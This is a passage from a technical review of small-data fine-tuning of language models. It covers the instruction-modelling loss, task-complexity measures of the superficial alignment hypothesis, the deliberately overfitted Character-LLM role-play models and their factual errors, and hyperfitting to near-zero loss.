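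Their version, which they call instruction modelling, adds a term for the request:

$$L_{\text{both}} = L_{\text{answer}} - \sum_{k=1}^{m}\log p(r_k \mid r_1,\dots,r_{k-1})$$

The extra term leaves out the fixed markers that separate the request from the answer. It gives the model more text to fit, so training depends less on a few short answers the model could memorise.

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B with each loss on seven datasets. They then used GPT-4 to compare the resulting models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

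| Training set | Examples | Share of tokens in requests | Win rate, answer only | Win rate, request and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 96% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 85% | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 77% | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 39% | 13.4% | 15.1% |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 36% | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 23% | 21.5% | 30.8% |
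| LIMA | 1,030 | 9% | 33.1% | 32.9% |

The win rate rose on every set except LIMA. The two largest relative gains came from sets with long requests and very short answers, where the ordinary loss covers only a small part of the text. In a separate experiment, the team drew between 1,000 and 35,000 examples from Tülu and kept the requests about ten times as long as the answers. The new loss helped more when there were fewer examples.

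Several measurements suggest that the models also overfitted less when the loss included the request. After ten epochs on LIMA, the model trained with the ordinary loss had an average error of 1.37 on the training answers and 1.32 on answers from Tülu, which it had not been trained on. Including the request raised the training error to 1.45 and lowered the Tülu error to 1.17. On all seven sets, the models' answers to their training prompts also overlapped less with the training answers.

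This is the most direct evidence against deliberate overfitting in small-data instruction tuning, because on six of the seven sets a change that reduced overfitting also produced answers that GPT-4 preferred. It does not completely isolate the effect of overfitting, because long requests often contain passages or worked examples that a model may benefit from learning to predict, apart from any effect on memorisation.

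In the most relevant case, LIMA, the new loss reduced error on unseen answers by 0.15 without clearly changing answer quality, as measured by win rate. The average score on 18 standard language tasks rose from 48.8 to 49.6, slightly above the pretrained model's 49.3, so the new loss also seems to have prevented some forgetting. If these differences hold up in repeated runs, LIMA-style training could have produced answers of the same quality without the overfitting.

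Shi and colleagues also tried to reduce overfitting with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's probabilities. At full strength, the penalty kept the LIMA-trained model's average on the standard tasks at 49.3, but its win rate against GPT-4, a harder comparison, dropped from 2.58% to 0.06%. The pretrained model scored 0.01%, so the penalty had prevented forgetting by preventing the model from becoming an assistant. Weaker penalties preserved the win rate but did not help on the standard tasks.

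The "Less" and "Alpagasus" sets come from automatic methods for picking good examples from larger collections. In additional experiments, the team compared four such selections with random samples of the same size, using the ordinary loss, and the random samples had the higher win rate against GPT-4 every time. In the Alpaca comparison, the rate was 2.84% for the random sample and 2.46% for the selected set. Together with LIMIT's successful random subsets, this suggests that a small set does not always need careful selection. This is weaker evidence about LIMA's own examples, which the team did not compare with a random sample.

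### Measuring how much a model needs to be told

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* restates the hypothesis as a claim about quantities of information. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program may use a pretrained model with weights θ, the complexity of reaching score δ on task T is:

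$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

P stands for any program, and P_θ for that program with access to the model. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. With access to a pretrained model, it might need only a few instructions and examples. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one when it has access to a pretrained model.

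No procedure can find the shortest program with certainty. The team instead built many working programs and measured them, and each one gives an upper limit on the complexity. The programs were of three kinds:

- a prompt containing instructions or examples, with the model's weights unchanged
- a set of training examples, which the program uses to fine-tune the model before answering
- a small set of added weights, such as LoRA produces

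The length includes the code and the prompt, examples or added weights, but not the model or standard software libraries. The team compressed text with the model itself, using about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. Text that the model already predicts well therefore adds little to the length. The average number of bits per token is the average loss divided by ln 2, so at an illustrative loss of 2, LIMA's 750,000 training tokens would take up about 270 kilobytes.

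The experiments used three recent open models (SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B), which solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems before adaptation.

| Pretrained model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, mathematics | 0.5 kilobytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B, mathematics | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B, English to French | 0.5 kilobytes | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |

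Pretraining used terabytes of text. The team's best mathematics score from an untrained copy of Olmo3 7B was 1.1%, against 67.6% from the pretrained model. These results strongly support the idea that pretraining supplies most of what such tasks require.

Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to predict that a few examples would bring a model to its best possible score, and showed that scores kept rising with more data. The new definition also answers this objection, because it requires only that a short program reach a high score, and the last few points may require much more information. SmolLM3's mathematics score, for instance, stopped improving only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

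This version of the hypothesis loses much of its practical appeal. It does not specify how short a program or how high a score must be, so it gives degrees of superficiality instead of a yes or no. It also does not count the work of finding the program. A developer might need thousands of examples and many trial runs to find the right half-kilobyte program, so a short program does not imply that a small training set is enough. Each program also serves only one task, whereas an assistant must handle many, and the scores do not measure what else changes in the model.

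The same framework helps describe what ordinary post-training does. After SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B went through post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes brought almost no further improvement. A short prompt was now enough for abilities that had previously needed long programs. Part of this effect may be familiarity, because the post-training data included examples from both tasks in this comparison.

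### Abilities that need more data

A small instruction set works best for teaching a model the form of an answer. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on increasing numbers of task examples and had GPT-4o classify its mistakes. Most of the reduction in formatting errors came with the first hundred examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the set grew into the thousands.

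They found that accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as P = aD^(1/b), where the constants a and b depend on the model and task. Their reported values of b for Llama-3 8B imply the following gains.

| Task | Effect of ten times as many examples on the score |
|---|---|
| School mathematics | × 1.35 |
| Two-step questions | × 1.34 |
| Following precise instructions, trained on similar requests | × 1.21 |
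| Following precise instructions, trained on general requests | × 1.12 |
| Programming | × 1.10 |

In mathematics, the fitted accuracy curve rises from about 36% with 100 examples to 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. The two rows for precise instructions again show that extra examples help more when they resemble the requests the model will eventually receive.

Fine-tuning could raise accuracy by teaching the model to reason or by making it use an existing ability more reliably. The half-kilobyte program for Olmo3 32B favours the second explanation, at least for school mathematics and a strong pretrained model. Experiments with a few hundred long worked solutions, covered in a later section, also favour it.

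*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) draws a similar distinction between tasks using a different method. It changed only the model's last step, which turns internal activity into token probabilities. The resulting model gave safe, non-toxic answers but did worse than a fully aligned model in mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. The task-complexity team objects that a model can contain knowledge that training the last layer alone cannot make accessible. On their measure, training that layer gave neither short programs nor high scores. The gap therefore shows the limits of such restricted tuning, but does not prove that the pretrained model lacked the ability.

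New facts are a clearer case, because pretraining cannot have supplied them. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended, and wrote a two-step question about each. For example, one event was that Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the question was who the father of that song's artist is. The pretrained model answered 12% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the events raised this to 37%, or to 55% if the model had first been trained on 2,700 other question-answering examples, most of them two-step questions or parts of such questions.

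Even with the relevant event in the prompt, the pretrained model scored only 34%. It scored 48% after fine-tuning on LIMA and 71% after fine-tuning on the 2,700 question-answering examples. LIMA's examples made the model better at using a fact from the prompt, but examples of the reasoning itself helped considerably more.

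## Character-LLM: historical figures trained to the point of overfitting

A model that only has to play Beethoven, who never learned to multiply, does not need to be good at arithmetic, as an assistant does. It needs to sound like him and remember his life, and ideally it should know nothing of the world after his death in 1827. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned nine models to this standard, each for a single historical or fictional person, and deliberately overfitted them.

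Shao and colleagues presented Character-LLM at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in December 2023. At the time, developers usually gave a chatbot a description of a character and asked it to play the part. The team thought a description was too limited to capture a living person. They expected a model to play the part better if it had trained on the character's experiences, including thoughts and feelings.

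### From a Wikipedia article to a script

Nobody has transcripts of Cleopatra's conversations, so the team had gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, write the experiences. For Beethoven, the process went as follows:

1. The team took his Wikipedia article as a profile and divided it into passages, each about a period or an aspect of his life.
2. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo one passage at a time and asked it to imagine 20 scenes, each with a type (chat, debate, discussion or speech), a location and a short background.
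3. They gave it each proposed scene again, together with the passage, and asked for a full script. Beethoven could speak or think, while the other characters could only speak, which kept the script within his point of view.
4. They fine-tuned a copy of LLaMA 7B on the finished scripts.

One of the published training scenes is based on Wikipedia's account of Beethoven's childhood lessons. His father advertised him as a six-year-old prodigy, the teaching often reduced him to tears, and an insomniac family friend dragged him out of bed at night to practise. In the script, his father and three other teachers push or praise him, while Beethoven never speaks and has five thoughts, mostly about wanting to play for pleasure.

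In another scene, Beethoven argues with Joseph Haydn late in the evening about how to perform a piece, until Haydn gives in and calls him a genius. Haydn did teach him in Vienna, but gpt-3.5-turbo made up the dialogue.

The method that Shao and colleagues describe as grounded in facts starts from factual passages, but its scripts add a great deal of fiction. The loss rewards the model equally for predicting a documented detail and an invented one, which matters more when a model trains on the same scenes many times.

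### One model per character

| Character | Scenes | Words | Updates in 10 epochs (approx.) | Interview questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleopatra VII | 1,400 | 723,000 | 220 | 148 |
| Lord Voldemort | 1,400 | 599,000 | 220 | 132 |
| Spartacus | 1,400 | 646,000 | 220 | 144 |
| Hermione Granger | 1,500 | 628,000 | 230 | 173 |
| Isaac Newton | 1,600 | 772,000 | 250 | 145 |
| Julius Caesar | 1,600 | 820,000 | 250 | 142 |
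| Ludwig van Beethoven | 1,600 | 663,000 | 250 | 132 |
| Socrates | 1,600 | 896,000 | 250 | 144 |
| Martin Luther King | 2,200 | 1,038,000 | 340 | 147 |
| Average | 1,600 | 754,000 | 250 | 145 |

Character-LLM prompted gpt-3.5-turbo for scripts of at least 1,200 words, but the scenes average about 470 words, in 13 turns of 36 words each. At a typical 1.3 tokens per word, each character has about a million tokens of training text, compared with LIMA's 750,000.

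Character-LLM trained each model only on its own character's scenes. In preliminary experiments, this separation made the role-playing more accurate. It also keeps one character's memories out of another's model, so that Caesar, for example, does not recall Cleopatra's childhood. However, every new role needs its own seven-billion-parameter model, whereas users of Crab, a later model by He, Huang and colleagues (2025), can configure the role they want.

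Every training example begins with an instruction to act like the character, using that person's tone, manner and vocabulary, followed by the place and situation. Users give the trained model the same kind of instruction. In the example in the *Character-LLM* code repository, Beethoven sits in a coffee shop in the afternoon, chatting with a man from the 21st century. This instruction contains no biography, so any facts in his answers must come from the model's weights. The model may have learned them from the training scenes or from LLaMA's pretraining.

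### The decision to overfit

The team trained each model for 10 epochs in batches of 64 scenes. With 1,600 scenes, that makes 25 updates per epoch and 250 in all, about half as many as in the LIMA run. Training one character took about an hour on eight GPUs.

Character-LLM covers the overfitting in one sentence. Shao and colleagues write that they "omit the dropout and let the model over-fit the training set". Perplexity on held-out data kept rising, but they accepted this because overfitting gave "better generation quality in our preliminary experiments".

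Character-LLM includes no table, perplexity curve or sample answers from those experiments, and it does not explain how the team judged quality. It also does not discuss why the team dropped dropout but kept weight decay, another standard remedy for overfitting. The paper is a clear example of deliberate overfitting, but it provides very little evidence that the choice was right.

The team also chose checkpoints by hand, as LIMA's had, from the models saved after 5 and 10 epochs. They used 10 held-out questions, compared with LIMA's 50 prompts. Ten questions are enough to reject a broken checkpoint but not to detect a modest difference. If one checkpoint gives the better answer 60% of the time, and a reader always recognises the better answer, that checkpoint would still tie or lose a ten-question comparison 37% of the time. The paper does not specify which characters use the 5-epoch model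 and which use the 10-epoch one.

Overfitting might suit a role-playing model better than an assistant, because playing a role depends partly on memorisation. When the assistant that Ghosh and colleagues tested named "Cheshire Cat" as the smallest breed of dog, it had copied a phrase from its training set into an unrelated answer. But a model playing Beethoven that repeats a training scene when asked about his father is doing roughly what its developers want, provided the scene is accurate.

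Another possible benefit is that an overfitted model rarely picks an improbable word. In this case, however, the team's sampling settings should already have had that effect. They generated answers at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature T changes the model's probability p for each token i as follows:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.2, the software raises every probability to the fifth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives word A a probability of 0.40, word B 0.35 and each of 25 other words 0.01. After rescaling, A has a probability of about 66% and B about 34%, while the other 25 words together have less than one chance in a million. The low temperature therefore almost eliminates unlikely words without any extra training. If the preliminary experiments used the same temperature, the gain in quality probably came from a change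 in which words the model gave the highest probabilities.

A simpler explanation is that the models needed more updates. If held-out perplexity was lowest after two epochs, as in *Instruct-SkillMix*, early stopping would have ended Beethoven's training after 50 updates. That may be too few for a pretrained model to learn the script format and a character's manner. The overfitting would then have been only a side effect of having few scenes, and LIMA's overfitting was perhaps a side effect too. Shao and colleagues kept the sets small because of cost. A larger set would have allowed 250 updates with less repetition, and comparing the resulting model with the original would show whether repetition itself has any value.

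### Teaching Beethoven not to know Python

LLaMA's pretraining gave it knowledge that no historical figure could have. Shao and colleagues call it "character hallucination" when the model shows such knowledge while playing a role. The term differs from the usual meaning of hallucination because the answer may be true. For example, a model playing Beethoven makes this mistake if it explains computer programming, even accurately.

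To prevent this, the team added fewer than 100 protective scenes per character. In these scenes, written by gpt-3.5-turbo, someone with an ordinary name, such as Lily or Miles, subtly tries to provoke the character into discussing things that did not exist in the character's era or people the character never knew. The character responds with confusion and, if it fits the personality, anger.

The paper's main example is a request to write Python code for quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. A Beethoven model trained without protective scenes called it "a bit tricky to explain" and then described how to divide the list into two parts and sort each one. The model trained with them replied that it did not understand the question and asked for an explanation.

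ChatGPT played the same roles from a description and was less consistent. Its Beethoven said he had never heard of Python but then compared sorting to composing music. Its Cleopatra had not heard of Python either, but she claimed that people in her time already used quicksort, and explained the method.

Character-LLM uses a small training set to narrow a model deliberately, an effect most developers worry about causing by accident. The lesson of feigning ignorance still has to generalise, since no set of 100 conversations could cover everything Beethoven did not know. Shao and colleagues report that the models feigned ignorance in response to new provocations, and that the protective scenes did not harm other parts of the performance. They give examples but no counts, and the only published comparison with a model trained without the scenes is the quicksort question.

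The paper's other examples suggest that the lesson generalised unevenly. The tuned Newton correctly said that aeroplanes did not exist in his time, and Voldemort said he had never taken one. Socrates, asked the same question, said that he feels excited when he takes a plane because he has never been on one. When asked for his favourite film, Voldemort chose *The Wizard of Oz* and said it reminded him of his own journey to find his true home.

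The untuned competitors of the same size made worse mistakes. In Alpaca's output, for example, Spartacus had driven a Ford Mustang the day before. The protective scenes therefore probably helped, but the examples cannot show how much.

Shao and colleagues call the aim "knowledge forgetting", but they also write that the models pretend to be unaware. Pretence fits the evidence better. A model that had forgotten quicksort could not explain it under any prompt, while a model that had learned to act ignorant might explain it if the user stopped addressing it as Beethoven. The team tested the models only in character, so they cannot distinguish forgetting from pretence.

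The difference matters in practice because, as Shao and colleagues warn, attackers could use lapses in a role to reach the model's full capabilities. If the knowledge remains in the model, protective scenes make such lapses less likely, but an attacker could still extract it.

### Interviews marked by GPT-3.5

The team tested the characters with 1,307 interview questions prepared with ChatGPT's help. Of these, 857 were single questions without earlier conversation. The other 450 belonged to longer interviews, 50 for each character, in which ChatGPT played a curious visitor and followed up when the character was evasive.

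GPT-3.5 then graded the answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions:

- memorisation, meaning correct and detailed facts about the character
- personality, including manner of speaking and emotional reactions
- values, meaning the character's convictions and way of judging situations
- hallucination, with higher grades for avoiding knowledge that the character could not have
- stability, meaning whether the performance held up over a long interview

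For each dimension, the prompt gave GPT-3.5 the character's profile and a list of steps to follow, and required it to write out its reasoning before giving a grade. The team found this more reliable than simply asking for a grade.

Shao and colleagues compared the tuned models with ChatGPT and with Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two assistants fine-tuned from the same LLaMA 7B. These three played each character from a prompt that included a paragraph about them. The tuned models scored higher than Alpaca and Vicuna on personality, memorisation, hallucination and stability. Overall they performed about as well as ChatGPT, which the researchers found surprising for such small models.

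The tuned models did less well on values. Shao and colleagues suspect that the models' shorter answers were the reason. A longer answer gives a judge more values to find, whether or not they are the character's. For example, when asked how he dealt with dissent in his inner circle, the tuned Caesar said in 23 words that he did not tolerate it and that his opponents "are eliminated". ChatGPT's Caesar used more than a hundred words, weighing persuasion against force and appealing to the good of Rome.

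This explanation is plausible because the training turns averaged only 36 words, and the fine-tuned models that Ghosh and colleagues studied also copied the length of their training answers. But it may be incomplete, because the scenes show a character arguing and reacting, and a model may learn a manner of speech from them better than a consistent set of beliefs.

The models also copied the format of the training scripts. After the goodbyes in one interview, the tuned Cleopatra produced a private thought about keeping her plans secret, and the ChatGPT interviewer replied that it had not caught that. These thoughts were useful in training for conveying feelings, but in a conversation they are a small example of a trained habit appearing where it doesn't belong.

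A more serious problem is that models from the GPT-3.5 family wrote the scenes, helped to write the questions, conducted the long interviews, graded the answers and were also among the models being compared. If GPT-3.5 portrays Beethoven inaccurately or as a stereotype, it could write that portrayal into the training data and later reward the tuned model for repeating it. Alpaca and Vicuna did not train on these scenes, so they could not learn the judge's version of each character from them.

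The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of overfitting, because Alpaca and Vicuna differ from the tuned models in training data, prompts and number of epochs. The tuned models' higher scores are reasonable evidence that training on scenes about a character helps a small model play that character, but a version trained for two epochs might have scored just as well.

### Beethoven's mother and other false memories

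Shao and colleagues argue that detailed case studies are more informative than human ratings, because many people know too little about the characters to judge them. However, one of their most prominent case studies contains a clear factual error.

When asked about his parents, the tuned Beethoven described a harsh father who beat him for his mistakes and a gentle, loving mother who helped him in his early years in Vienna, "where she worked as a seamstress to make ends meet". Shao and colleagues present this answer as a success. They note that ChatGPT's account of the father was correct but almost repeated Wikipedia's wording, whereas their model answered "with memories and emotions", more like a real person.

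Beethoven's mother cannot have supported him in Vienna. She died in Bonn on 17 July 1787, according to the museum and archive Beethoven-Haus Bonn, and he did not move to Vienna until November 1792.

Beethoven had made one earlier journey to Vienna, in 1787 at the age of 16, but it does not support the claim. The date comes from Beethoven-Haus Bonn's *Ludwig van Beethoven, Brief an Joseph von Schaden in Augsburg*, the archive's entry for a letter he wrote that September. In the letter, he recalls finding his mother still alive but gravely ill with consumption, and calls her a good, kind mother. The tuned model described her character correctly but got the specific memory wrong.

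That memory also makes the answer vivid. Alpaca, playing Beethoven, gave a vague answer about a strong-willed mother who taught him to think for himself, which is less interesting but harder to disprove. A judge instructed to reward detailed facts, as GPT-3.5 was when scoring memorisation, will tend to favour the answer about the seamstress unless it checks the dates.

The error has two likely sources. If gpt-3.5-turbo put the seamstress into a training scene, the tuned model memorised fiction, which overfitting would have made more likely. If she appears in none of the scenes, the tuned model invented her during the interview, despite repeated training on Beethoven's life. The training data is public, so a search could show which explanation is right.

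In at least one other case, a model contradicted its training data. One of the published training scenes for Martin Luther King correctly places him at the Lincoln Memorial on 28 August 1963, at the March on Washington for Jobs and Freedom. In an interview about the Black church, the model tuned to play King dated the march to 1968. A model overfitted to a set of scenes can evidently still fail to recall their contents when asked in a different way.

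The long interviews contain further inventions. The simulated Beethoven claimed to have met Mozart as a boy and again many years later, when he was a well-known composer himself. Mozart died in 1791, before Beethoven settled in Vienna. The simulated Beethoven also said that he wrote his piano sonatas nos. 14 to 21 shortly after the boyhood meeting, but Beethoven was about 30 when he composed no. 14, the *Moonlight*. The ChatGPT interviewer accepted these claims and called them fascinating.

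The model trained on the life of Hermione Granger, a character from the *Harry Potter* novels, gave an answer in which she had joined a society for the welfare of elves after learning about it while researching an article. In the novels she founded the society, and ChatGPT's answer in the same role got this right. ChatGPT's general knowledge was more reliable for this question than the other model's specific training.

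The team probably introduced some of the strangest answers in the appendix by mistake. When asked where they come from, Caesar, Socrates and Cleopatra all give the same answers, with only the speaker's name changed. Vicuna's Cleopatra introduces herself as Julius Caesar. The repetition occurs for all four models compared, so someone most likely copied Caesar's answers into the other tables. The tuned Cleopatra's claim to come from Rome is therefore poor evidence that the model was confused, and the tables are a weak basis for counting any kind of error.

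### The comparisons that are missing

A direct test of deliberate overfitting would need at least two versions of the same character, trained on the same scenes. Training would stop at the lowest held-out perplexity for one version and continue to the tenth epoch for the other. Judges would compare the two versions' answers without knowing which was which. Shao and colleagues may have done something like this in their preliminary experiments, but they published only the conclusion.

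Human judges would also have to check facts, and the team objects that most people do not know the characters well. That objection is fair for Spartacus, about whom little reliable information exists. It is less convincing for Beethoven, whose life scholars have documented in detail, or for Hermione, whom millions of readers know. A few specialists could have usefully checked GPT-3.5's grades for memorisation by marking errors in a sample of answers.

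The team did not measure general ability either. They argue that a model playing a mathematician may struggle with hard problems as long as its views about mathematics are believable. That is reasonable for a character in a game, but a Newton meant to tutor students in physics must be good at physics as well as convincing as Newton.

The models may well have lost some general ability. They trained for five or ten epochs on very uniform text, and out-of-domain scores in *EvoLM* were already falling after the fourth epoch. There are no benchmark scores from before and after tuning to confirm the loss.

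It is also unclear how the models behave without the instruction to act as their character. Every scene used to train the Beethoven model began with that instruction, so the persona might depend on it. But after 250 updates on Beethoven data alone, the model might answer as Beethoven by default. Asking it ordinary questions with no mention of Beethoven would be a simple test.

Most of these tests would need few resources. The team released all nine models and their training scenes, and the repository's training command saves a checkpoint after every epoch. With those files and about an hour on eight GPUs, another group could train a new Beethoven model and compare its checkpoints from the first epoch to the tenth.

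## Hyperfitting: training a model to near-zero loss on 2,000 texts

Shao and colleagues reported that overfitting improved their characters' answers, but published no measurements. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) took overfitting much further in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* and measured the results. They fine-tuned pretrained models on a small set of texts until the training loss was almost zero, which they call hyperfitting, and asked people to compare the output with human writing.

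The training set was 2,000 randomly chosen passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, or about half a million tokens. The passages contain no requests, answers or persona, so the models could not learn an assistant's format from them. The team went through the set 20 times in batches of eight, for a total of 5,000 updates, about ten times as many as in the LIMA run. They trained all the weights without weight decay, and used a very low learning rate, 10⁻⁶, to keep each update small and preserve what the models had learned in pretraining.

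Loss on held-out passages never fell, even at the start. A developer who used early stopping would therefore have kept the original model.

### Repetition under greedy decoding

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, often makes a pretrained model repeat itself. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, did this when given the opening of a story about a man remembering a family holiday. It wrote "He had to tell her he was going to be a dad" and repeated the sentence until it reached the length limit. After hyperfitting, the model continued the story with a ring, a wedding and a dinner for the guests.

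Developers usually avoid loops by choosing tokens at random. Nucleus sampling, a common method, draws the next token from the smallest group of top candidates whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90%. This allows some variety while excluding very unlikely tokens.

Carlsson and colleagues measured repetition with the type-token ratio:

$$\text{type-token ratio} = \frac{\text{number of different tokens}}{\text{total number of tokens}}$$

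The ratio of different words to total words is 0.8 for "The cat saw the dog", which has four different words out of five. Longer texts reuse more words, so the team computed the ratio on the last 96 tokens of each text. Human texts scored about 0.74. When a text scored below about 0.4, the annotators never agreed that it was good. A high ratio does not guarantee quality, since a string of unrelated words would also score very well.

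### Human preferences

The main comparison used 300 openings of 32 tokens, 100 each from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News. Freelance annotators compared the original continuation of each opening with a model's and chose the better one or called them equally good. Three annotators judged each pair. The percentages below are the share of judgements in which the model's continuation won or tied, for texts of 256 tokens including the opening.

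| Model | Original, greedy | Original, nucleus sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy | Type-token ratio under greedy decoding, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% | 0.17, 0.60 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% | 0.32, 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% | 0.35, 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | – | 52.4% | 0.51, 0.62 |

Hyperfitting clearly improved greedy decoding in all four models. The gain over nucleus sampling was smaller, and only 4.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B. With about 900 judgements per model, chance could plausibly produce a difference of that size. On shorter continuations of 96 tokens, the hyperfitted 8B model scored 50.1% and the original with nucleus sampling scored 50.5%. TinyLlama gained at both lengths, so hyperfitting seems to help most with weak models and long texts.

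Carlsson and colleagues also conclude that hyperfitted models can outperform models with ten times as many parameters. The hyperfitted 8B model scored higher than the original 70B model, but the 70B model used greedy decoding. The team did not test the 70B model with nucleus sampling, which had raised the original 8B model's score by 13 points.

### Confident predictions and high perplexity

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

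$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when every token is equally likely. Unlike loss, it does not depend on which token actually comes next. On the human-written test texts, hyperfitting lowered the average entropy of Llama 3.1 8B from 3.47 to 1.46 and raised the average probability of its top token from 48% to 74%.

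The model's perplexity on the 32-token openings rose from 36 to 389. A news text containing the phrase "press coverage of Manchester City" shows how greater confidence raises perplexity. After "Manchester", the original model gave "United" a probability of 42% and "City" 21%. The hyperfitted model gave "United" 93% and "City" 2%, so its loss on the correct word was 3.9 instead of 1.6. Neither "Manchester" nor "United" occurs in the 2,000 training passages, so the model must have learned the association in pretraining.

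As in the earlier example with words A and B, the most probable word was the same before and after training. "Manchester United" would be fine in a story the model made up, but it is the wrong club for this article.

### The check for copying

A model that has almost memorised 2,000 passages might write well by reciting them. To check, Carlsson and colleagues generated another 1,000 texts per model and looked for the longest sequence each text shared with the training set. Fewer than 2% shared more than 10 consecutive tokens. The longest copy in the main set of outputs was 40 tokens.

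The team also built a citation blocker. Whenever the last five tokens matched a sequence in the training set, it finished the current word and then ruled out the next token of that sequence. Blocking changed the annotators' ratings very little. On the longer texts, the score went from 34.3% to 35.0% for TinyLlama, from 45.2% to 44.1% for DeepSeek and from 42.9% to 41.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

These results rule out recitation as the main source of the improvement. Short borrowed phrases did become more common in fiction, where the share of Llama 3.1 8B's continuations with an overlap of more than five tokens rose from 38% to 85%. The share for Wikipedia stayed at 4%. Exact matching also misses borrowed content that has been reworded, such as many of the false claims that Ghosh and colleagues traced to related training examples.

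### Changing the training passages

The content of the training passages does not fully determine which token a hyperfitted model ranks as most probable. Carlsson and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B on the same passages with two of them swapped in the training order, and again with the whole order shuffled. Any two of the resulting models disagreed on the most probable next token about 30% of the time.

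The kind of training text also made a large difference. A model trained on 2,000 BBC News passages won or tied 66% of comparisons, against 51% for one trained on Wikipedia and 41% for the one trained on fiction. The news model continued fiction better than the fiction model did. The team trained one model on each kind of text, so some of the gap may be due to chance. They found no clear link between the type of text a model was trained on and the type it continued well.

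In another experiment, the team trained TinyLlama on fewer passages but kept the number of updates at 5,000. The type-token ratio stayed above 0.5 with as few as 16 passages, each repeated 2,500 times. It dropped sharply with eight passages, which meant that every batch contained the same text. Very little text is evidently enough to reduce repetition, although the team did not ask annotators to judge these models.

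The ratio declined at first as the number of passages fell from 2,000, so repeating each passage more often did not help. The team did not try training on 40,000 different passages once each, which would also take 5,000 updates, so the study, like LIMA, cannot show that overfitting itself improved the writing.

Carlsson and colleagues suspect that the very low training loss matters. A bad token can still outrank a correct token that has a probability of 0.3, but not one that has a probability of 0.95. They hypothesise that a model trained to rank a good token first will also do so on new texts, even when it gives a low probability to the exact token the human author chose. They call this "top-rank encouragement" and leave it as an open question.

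### Why lowering the temperature has a different effect

Hyperfitting and lowering the temperature both reduce entropy, but *Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that hyperfitting is not equivalent to building a low temperature into the model.

Suppose a story has started to loop and reads "She smiled. She smiled. She". The example below uses invented probabilities and, for simplicity, only three possible next words.

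| Next word | Original model | Original at temperature 0.2 | Hyperfitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| smiled | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| turned | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| left | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Changing the temperature raises every probability to the same power before rescaling, so "smiled" keeps the highest probability at any temperature above zero. The last two columns contain the same three numbers in a different order, so they have the same entropy, but greedy decoding continues the loop in one and breaks it in the other.

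Li and colleagues compared a hyperfitted TinyLlama with the original model on 30 sequences of 256 tokens. They hyperfitted it on 2,000 samples for 260 epochs, compared with 20 in the original hyperfitting study. They then lowered the original model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the hyperfitted model.

| | Original | Original at temperature 0.59 | Hyperfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 2.083 | 0.875 | 0.862 |
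| Type-token ratio | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.684 |
| Repetition of two-word sequences | 0.592 | 0.604 | 0.140 |
| Same first choice as the original | 100% | 99.7% | 57.0% |

Lowering the temperature could not have helped under greedy decoding, because it doesn't change which token ranks first. The tiny differences between the first two columns are presumably rounding errors. More informatively, the hyperfitted model's first choice differed from the original's in 43% of steps. The team also checked how the original model had ranked 256 of the hyperfitted model's choices. About 61% had ranked first, 26% between second and tenth, and 13% lower, some below 200th place.

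Overfitting can therefore change the order of the top-ranked candidate tokens, which is the most likely source of any gain in Character-LLM's low-temperature answers. It is unknown whether this reordering happened in Character-LLM, because its models trained for far fewer updates.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to favour certain words everywhere. They found the 500 tokens whose rank had risen most on average, and gave each a fixed bonus in the original model. Even a very small bonus lowered the type-token ratio from 0.449 to 0.409, and the largest lowered it to 0.215. A fixed list of favoured words therefore cannot explain the improvement, at least in this form, and the new ranking seems to depend on the context.

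### Training only the last layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last layer's output determines the token probabilities. Li and colleagues compared each layer's output before and after hyperfitting. In TinyLlama, the early layers' outputs changed little. The largest change came in the last of the 22 layers, where the distance between the old and new outputs rose from 22.0 to 81.6.

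The outputs of the last layer also varied in more directions. The team measured this with the participation ratio, which is usually defined as:

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

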